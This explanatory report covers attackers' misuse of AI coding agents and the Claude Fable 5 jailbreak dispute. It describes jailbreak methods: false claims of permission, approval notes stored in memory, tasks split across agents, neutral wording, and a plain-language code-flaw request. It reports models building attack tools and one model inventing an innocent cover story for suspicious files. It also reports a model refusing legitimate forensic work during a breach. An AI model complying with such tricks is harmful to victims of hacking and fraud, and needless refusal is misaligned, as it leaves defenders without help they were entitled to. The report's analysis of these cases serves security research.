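In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of logs from attackers who had used AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These tools log prompts on the user's machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake.

Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't give the total number of logs or attackers. It describes about ten operations in detail. One left 64 sessions, while another left two very long ones in which the model carried out more than 4,200 actions. For a third, Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files but no conversation. The cases concern hacking, fraud and bulk email, so they provide no evidence of how people ask for help with biological or chemical weapons.

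Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most often, the attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied. The table gives the main methods.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Claiming ownership or permission | Someone building a tool to flood websites with traffic said it was for testing a home network |
| Calling the work a contest or bug bounty | A Chinese-speaking user described live camera services as part of a hacking contest |
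| Saving the claim in the model's memory | A fraudster stored a note that all targets had prior approval, which then applied to every session |
| Splitting up the task | The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents |
| Neutral wording | The same operators replaced aggressive verbs with ordinary ones |

False claims of permission work because the models have no way to check them. Mismatched generalization does not explain these cases, since the models could read the requests, and safety training usually covers plain-language requests for hacking help. In one case, a user wanted to email millions of people about changes to "their" accounts on a website. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the emails were close to phishing. When the user replied that the recipients were former members, the model withdrew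 its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

Honest security testers also say they have permission. Talos's logs include an apparently legitimate researcher who worked within the rules of a bug bounty and used a model to produce more than 40 findings. A model that accepted every claim of permission would help criminals, but rejecting every unproven claim would make it useless to this researcher. Checking who the user is might solve this problem, but a decoder or broader training on unusual forms would not.

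Splitting a task and choosing neutral words are closer to the disguises that researchers have studied. Hephaestus is a real example of the "mosaic prompts" that Glukhov and colleagues described, because no single agent's task looked like a complete attack. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused any part of it. The neutral wording resembles Karne's indirect questions, which also got past safeguards without encoding. So far, experiments on readable requests seem to match real attackers' methods better than experiments on ciphers do.

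Attackers also wrote to the models in Turkish, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, apparently because they spoke those languages. None of these is among the rarest languages, where models' refusals are weakest. In one Portuguese case, the model recognized and declined a request for a fake form to collect passwords. Talos doesn't report anyone translating a request to get around a refusal.

The models sometimes refused. Several inexperienced bug hunters received requests for proof of authorization, though at times they only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty. The model helping with the traffic-flooding tool began to resist only after it had built the basic version. By then, its user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Talos concludes that refusals accomplished little. They did make work harder for this user, who could not program well and had to keep persuading the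 model to fix faults. A skilled attacker would have depended less on the model.

### Why attackers may not have needed ciphers

Attackers have no reason to learn a complicated method while a simple one works, and even after a refusal, a cipher may not be the easiest alternative. If an uncensored model can do the task, they can avoid safeguards altogether by using it. One Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one case, the agent went on to copy a database of more than 1,300 users.

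Ciphers are also poorly suited to this kind of work. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results over hundreds of steps, most of them in ordinary text that a monitor can inspect. A jailbreak may make the agent worse at its task, as Zhu and colleagues' early trial suggested. A single question about a dangerous chemical is much easier to encode, so ciphers may still appear in other kinds of misuse even though they are absent from hacking logs.

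The logs come only from attackers careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful attackers may also disguise their requests better. If about ten attackers were a random sample of all attackers and none used a cipher, up to 26% of all attackers could still be using ciphers, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Talos examined more logs than it described, so the real limit may be lower, but calculating it requires the total number examined.

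The logs came to light because of mistakes in handling files, not because a classifier flagged a conversation, so a cipher that fooled every safeguard would still have appeared in them. An analyst reading the file would probably have noticed it. The logs are therefore fairly good evidence that ciphers were rare among careless attackers using coding tools in this period. We can infer little from them about what attackers will do if developers stop accepting claims of permission.

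Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) analyzed a second set of logs, from more persistent attackers. The files came from the infrastructure of attackers who took about 150 gigabytes of data from organizations linked to the Mexican government. The logs include attempts to jailbreak Claude and repeated revisions of prompts. The adaptive searches in Nasr and colleagues' study automated this kind of manual revision.

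### Developers' own threat reports

Developers can see far more conversations than outside researchers, but they can report only the misuse they detect. Google describes a suspected Chinese group that used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, from researching targets and phishing methods to moving through a victim's network and removing data. Google's account covers what the group wanted help with, which is useful for defending networks, but not how it worded its requests.

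Even a complete count of wordings would be misleading if detection depended on reading the text. Suppose 1,000 harmful conversations include 50 in cipher, and a classifier catches 60% of the plain ones but only 2% of those in cipher. The developer would find 570 plain conversations and one in cipher, so ciphers would make up about 0.2% of its reported cases but 5% of the actual misuse.

Developers can partly avoid this bias by finding accounts in other ways and then reading everything those accounts sent. For example, a victim's report or a server address linked to earlier attacks can lead them to an account. A threat report that separated these cases from those a classifier flagged would give a much better idea of how often attackers use disguises.

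### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports the UK institute's results, citing the model's safety document. The institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Anthropic nevertheless said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered this one too narrow to count.

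Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, and their report reached the government. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

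Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the suspension. It withstood the attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later in July, but that audit tested the repaired system, so its results don't show how well the June version would have resisted them.

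Extra caution in cybersecurity also hinders defenders. Cisco Talos reports that during a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyze forensic data, which delayed the response. Talos calls this a "safety penalty", because attackers can use models without such limits.

### A jailbreak in plain language

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak that led to the suspension essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It apparently involved no cipher, rare language or verse. Programmers make requests like this every day, but a model has to find a flaw to fix it, and an attacker can use the same information to break in.

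The harmful and harmless versions of this request may be identical, so a filter cannot separate them by decoding or rewording the text. The new classifier blocks the request, and therefore also blocks some ordinary programming.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and disputed the suspension. The flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

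The government made much less of its reasoning public. Its letter to Anthropic didn't include specific details of the concern, and officials described the source only as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. CNAS also mentions reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, and it treats the severity as unresolved.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it does not show what the same technique would have found in other code. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so the worry is that Fable could find flaws weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. By Anthropic's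 account, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though that judgment was about the system as a whole and did not rate this jailbreak.

The exploit code is the weakest point in Anthropic's case. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers let many such requests through. But the classifiers should block exploit development, which is listed as high-risk, so the safeguards seem to have failed at least once, even though the code was of little use to an attacker.

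The list also shows how Anthropic deals with the claims of permission in Talos's logs. Anthropic says authorization separates legitimate high-risk work from harmful work. Since it can't yet limit access to users it knows are legitimate, it intends to block high-risk work for all Fable users. If the classifiers apply this rule consistently, attackers can't get around it by claiming permission, but professional testers also lose a useful tool.

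### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that they modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

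The draft scale for cybersecurity runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
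- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Raters can raise it, for example if no quick repair is possible, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every scanner can detect it.

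Anthropic would probably have won the Fable dispute under the same rule. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was only informational, however easy it was to use. Someone who thought the technique could find harder flaws would score the capability gain above zero and might reach a much higher level. The scale makes the disagreement more precise, but resolving it would require tests on more code.

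CNAS proposed its own four criteria while Fable was still suspended. The table matches them with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it last through long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
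| How many people could get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Adding depth is useful because a disguise may work for one question but become impractical over hundreds of steps, and the attackers in Talos's logs mostly needed long sessions. CNAS also wants government bodies, rather than the developer, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. This would have settled the main factual question about Fable without relying on Anthropic's own comparison.

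Raters can use either scale only for a jailbreak that someone has reported, and the rating describes it at one moment. Under Anthropic's draft, a new cipher would score zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher kept it confidential, and the maximum once somebody published it. Raters using the draft can raise the level for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability that will take a long time to patch, which might include a model's ability to learn new ciphers.

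By November, five months after the suspension, the plan had reached the wider industry, though still as a proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed a rating system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match criteria in Anthropic's draft.

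### Who learns about a jailbreak

Developers can fix or prepare for a jailbreak only if someone tells them about it. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This helps when one technique works on several companies' models, but outside researchers don't automatically see what the members share.

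Researchers who find a jailbreak may struggle to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says developers often give no clear way to reach the right team, so its authors had to rely on personal contacts. It contrasts Anthropic's tightly restricted program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics with its open, unpaid program for cybersecurity. It attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable suspension, not to the severity of the risks.

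There is a case for publishing cybersecurity jailbreaks but keeping weapons jailbreaks secret. A published cybersecurity jailbreak may help defenders as well as attackers, whereas instructions for getting weapons advice from a model have few legitimate uses. But secrecy limits what outside researchers can learn about unfamiliar attacks. If a new cipher defeated a biology classifier, the developer could train against it, but researchers elsewhere wouldn't know that the cipher had worked and couldn't test whether the fix also stopped similar ones.

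### Releases that depend on safeguards

The Fable case quickly affected OpenAI, which on June 26 limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar cybersecurity concerns. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but did not want such government access to become the normal process. Anthropic reportedly agreed to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity.

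Anthropic has also promised designated government partners early access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. Whoever decides on the release will then have to judge how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. Fable returned after a new filter blocked the one technique in dispute, but the next jailbreak may take a form that existing filters weren't built to detect.
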